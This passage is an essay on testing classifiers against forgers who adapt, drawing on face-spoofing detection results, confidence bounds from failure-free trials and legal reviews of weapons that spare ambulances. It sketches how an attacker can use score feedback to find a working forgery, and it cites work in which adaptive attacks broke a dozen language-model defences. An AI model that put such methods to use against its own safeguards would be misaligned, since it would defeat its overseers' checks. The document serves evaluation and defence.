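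The best figures in different rows often belong to different algorithms, but a buyer usually gets only one. In the impersonation test, one Cyberlink algorithm missed 18% of type 1 fakes, 1% of silicone masks, 13% of type 4 and 1.2% of type 7. Pooling those pictures gives a miss rate of about 5%, because type 7 supplied most of them. An attacker who knows the results will choose type 1 and succeed 18% of the time. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the total beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation and most types of evasion.

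In one evaluation, any picture that the software couldn't process counted as a detected attack. That rule suits a bank, which can ask the customer to try again. A weapon that followed it would treat an ambulance as a fake if thick smoke made the image unreadable, so test results for an exemption classifier should list unreadable cases and what the system did with them.

The NIST test used stored pictures and covered only software that works without special hardware or the user's cooperation. It also left out injection attacks, in which someone feeds a false video directly into the system, bypassing the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial systems, including active ones, which ask the user to do something. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that in the department's latest round, only one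 of twelve passive systems met the limit for accepted attacks. That system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One of the six active systems accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit.

In an earlier round, the median system missed 2% of attacks using screens and printouts, but one missed 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Error rates also varied by smartphone. A buyer therefore learns little from the industry's typical performance and needs results for a particular product on the devices its users own.

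NIST evaluates age estimation in a track separate from these tests, and Hanaoka and colleagues exclude disguises and cosmetics from it. Hanaoka (2025) notes in *FATE* that services usually need attack detection as well as age estimation. A service could do well on tests of both and still be fooled by drawn-on stubble, because the face under it is real and live.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers present 300 forged vehicles, chosen independently, and the classifier accepts none of them. If its true acceptance rate for such forgeries were 1%, the chance of 300 rejections would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure bound the rate at 3/n, so bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If the classifier accepts one forgery, the testers need about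 473 trials instead of 300 to support the 1% figure.

The best algorithm in NIST's impersonation test missed none of 207 pictures of silicone masks. The report gives the uncertainty as plus or minus zero because its method draws new samples from the observed results, and any sample drawn from 207 successes contains only successes. By the calculation above, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.4%.

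The bound is also looser if several pictures show the same forgery. Thirty photographs of each of ten forged trucks are closer to ten trials than to 300. If none of the ten trucks fools the classifier, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of such trucks would.

Even a true success rate of 1% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A platform allows that many attempts if it lets users repost rejected material indefinitely.

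### Opponents who learn from failure

These calculations assume that each forgery is drawn independently from the same pool, but a real opponent uses the result of one attempt to design the next. Suppose a forgery has ten details, each with two possible versions, and only one of the 1,024 combinations fools the classifier. Testers who try 300 combinations at random have about a 75% chance of missing it. Now suppose an opponent sees the classifier's score after each attempt, and each detail affects the score separately. By changing one detail at a time and keeping whatever raises the score, he can find the working combination within 11 attempts and then use copies of it that all succeed.

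Defences have often passed fixed tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers got past ten methods of detecting altered images, then seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, then all thirteen defences in a later evaluation. The seven from 2018 had mostly obscured how the classifier responds to small changes in an image, which standard attacks use as a guide. Those attacks then fail, but altered images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them in another way.

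More recent defences have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 11 defences against adversarial patches and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 language-model defences, most with an attack success rate above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, the most attack-resistant image detector fell from 83.9% accuracy to 1.75%, so the attack flipped about 98% of its correct answers.

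Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it. One performed well until the attacker stopped relying on the defence's misleading sensitivities, and then its accuracy collapsed. Another, which rebuilt pictures more realistically, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that defences were relatively robust if they used complex or random models, or checked for properties that all patches share. Adaptive tests can therefore distinguish good defences from bad ones, which fixed tests often fail to do.

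Many of these results assume an attacker with full access to the model. Such attacks are closer to those a platform faces than to those a soldier could carry out at a checkpoint without a similar model to practise on.

### A test protocol

Testers should start by writing down a threat model, a description of what the opponent wants, knows and can change, and what resources it has. For a weapon, the opponent might be a unit that can repaint trucks, copy radio codes and practise on an openly available detector, but gets only one approach per truck. For a filter that removes nudity, it might be a pornographer with a hundred accounts and immediate feedback. A good result against one of these opponents is weak evidence of robustness against the other.

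A robustness test should include whole families of manipulation that were kept out of training. If a vehicle classifier was trained on painted crosses and printed patches, the test should include planted signs or copied beacons. New photographs of the same painted trucks would mostly measure how well the classifier had memorized its training examples.

*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) shows how much a detector's error rate can rise on images from outside its training collection. They trained simple detectors of fake faces on top of 24 existing image networks, using four collections of pictures. The detector with the lowest error on its own training collection averaged 1.6% there and 32% on the other three. A specialist network made no errors on one collection but had error rates between 47% and 61% on the others, which is close to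 chance. The collections differ in cameras and lighting as well as in the fakes, so not all of the increase comes from unfamiliar attacks.

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for a kind of mask that was absent from training. The best detector had an error rate of 1.95% for one way of presenting the mask, and a different detector was best for another, at 4.43%. A buyer who has to choose one detector in advance therefore can't count on getting both error rates. The detectors were trained on three collections instead of one, which may have helped.

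Next, testers should use the results of their earlier attempts to adapt their attacks. They need a fixed budget of time and money. They should also have no stake in the defence, because developers attacking their own product have an incentive to stop too soon. For each manipulation, testers should record how much of the budget they had spent when it first worked. The attacks should come from people as well as software. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario where fixed attacks had failed.

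The test should cover the whole chain, from the sensor to the final decision. Zheng and colleagues found that how accurately a defence detected patches was a poor guide to how well it worked, and that a better guide was whether the detector still found the object the patch was meant to hide. Evaluators should likewise judge an exemption classifier by whether the system spared the protected object, such as an ambulance.

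Human reviewers should be tested together with the classifier. Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of forged vehicles, and reviewers miss 20% of forgeries in a separate exercise. When the reviewers check every vehicle the classifier accepts, the only forgeries they see are those good enough to fool it. If they miss 60% of those, 18% of all forgeries get past both checks, rather than the 6% implied by multiplying the two separate results. Reviewers should also meet forgeries unannounced and about as rarely as they would at work, because someone who expects every second vehicle to be false will look harder than someone who has seen only real ambulances for a month.

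Testers should repeat their tests after deployment whenever the developer retrains the classifier, the threshold or sensors change, or a new forgery appears. A platform can do this continuously by posting its own test material from ordinary accounts. An army can keep a few vehicles for trials on its own ranges and copy any forgery it captures.

### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no test method or acceptable error rate, and each state reviews its own weapons. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews new weapons under its own policy. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. This is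 the right kind of test, but the directive does not specify how hard the testers must try.

A legal review of the weapon should give most weight to false denials, including those under stripping and in the worst-served group. If the weapon attacks a real ambulance because someone has stripped the marks, the reviewers have to ask whether users can direct the weapon reliably at military targets. If it spares a military truck with a forged red cross, it has failed militarily, but holding fire breaks no rule. The reviewers still can't ignore these false grants, because a commander who has lost soldiers to forged ambulances may raise the threshold or switch the exemption off, and the weapon in use would then differ from the one the lawyers approved.

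A scorecard can help reviewers set conditions on a weapon's use. Suppose a classifier fails to spare 1% of marked ambulances in clear daylight and 30% in smoke. The reviewers might require an operator's approval before the weapon acts, except in open country by day. An average of the two figures would hide the reason for this restriction.

Testers would need about 15,000 independent trials with no failures to bound the false denial rate at 0.1% under each of five manipulations. That is too many to stage with real vehicles, so testers will have to simulate most of them. They should also check a sample outdoors, since printed patches often perform differently from digital ones.

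Frequent retraining makes it unclear when a weapon has changed enough to need another review. One workable rule would be to rerun the automated tests after every change and hold a full review if any figure on the scorecard worsens by more than an agreed amount. That amount should be smallest for false denials.

### What nobody can measure

On a test range, testers know which vehicles are ambulances because they put them there. After a strike in a war zone, investigators may find only a burnt chassis, and the two sides may disagree about who was inside. Suppose an army reviews 200 strikes and confirms that 170 hit military vehicles and 4 hit medical ones, with 26 unresolved. The share that hit medical vehicles is then between 2% and 15%, and only more evidence can narrow that range. This share is not the rate of false denials, which also depends on how many medical vehicles the weapon encountered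 and spared.

Spared vehicles leave even less evidence, because successful forgers go unnoticed. The number of known forgeries may fall because forgers have given up or because they have improved. Platforms that check users' ages have a similar problem, since they seldom know the real ages of users who pass.

NIST keeps its test pictures of fake faces secret on its own computers and names only the types that several developers can already detect. This makes it harder to build software that does well on the test but poorly elsewhere. But outsiders can't tell whether the 4,573 pictures of type 7 show thousands of different fakes or a handful, or whether any of them resembles an attack they expect. The data also becomes less secret with use, because every result gives developers a hint about the hidden pictures. The 2023 test limited each developer to two algorithms, and the continuing age track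 accepts one submission from each developer every four months.

A military could keep its images secret and still publish how many different vehicles it tested, what budget the attackers had and how often each family of manipulation worked. Outsiders could use those figures to judge the test, but a forger could also use them to choose which manipulation to try first. A state therefore has a reason to withhold the most important results.
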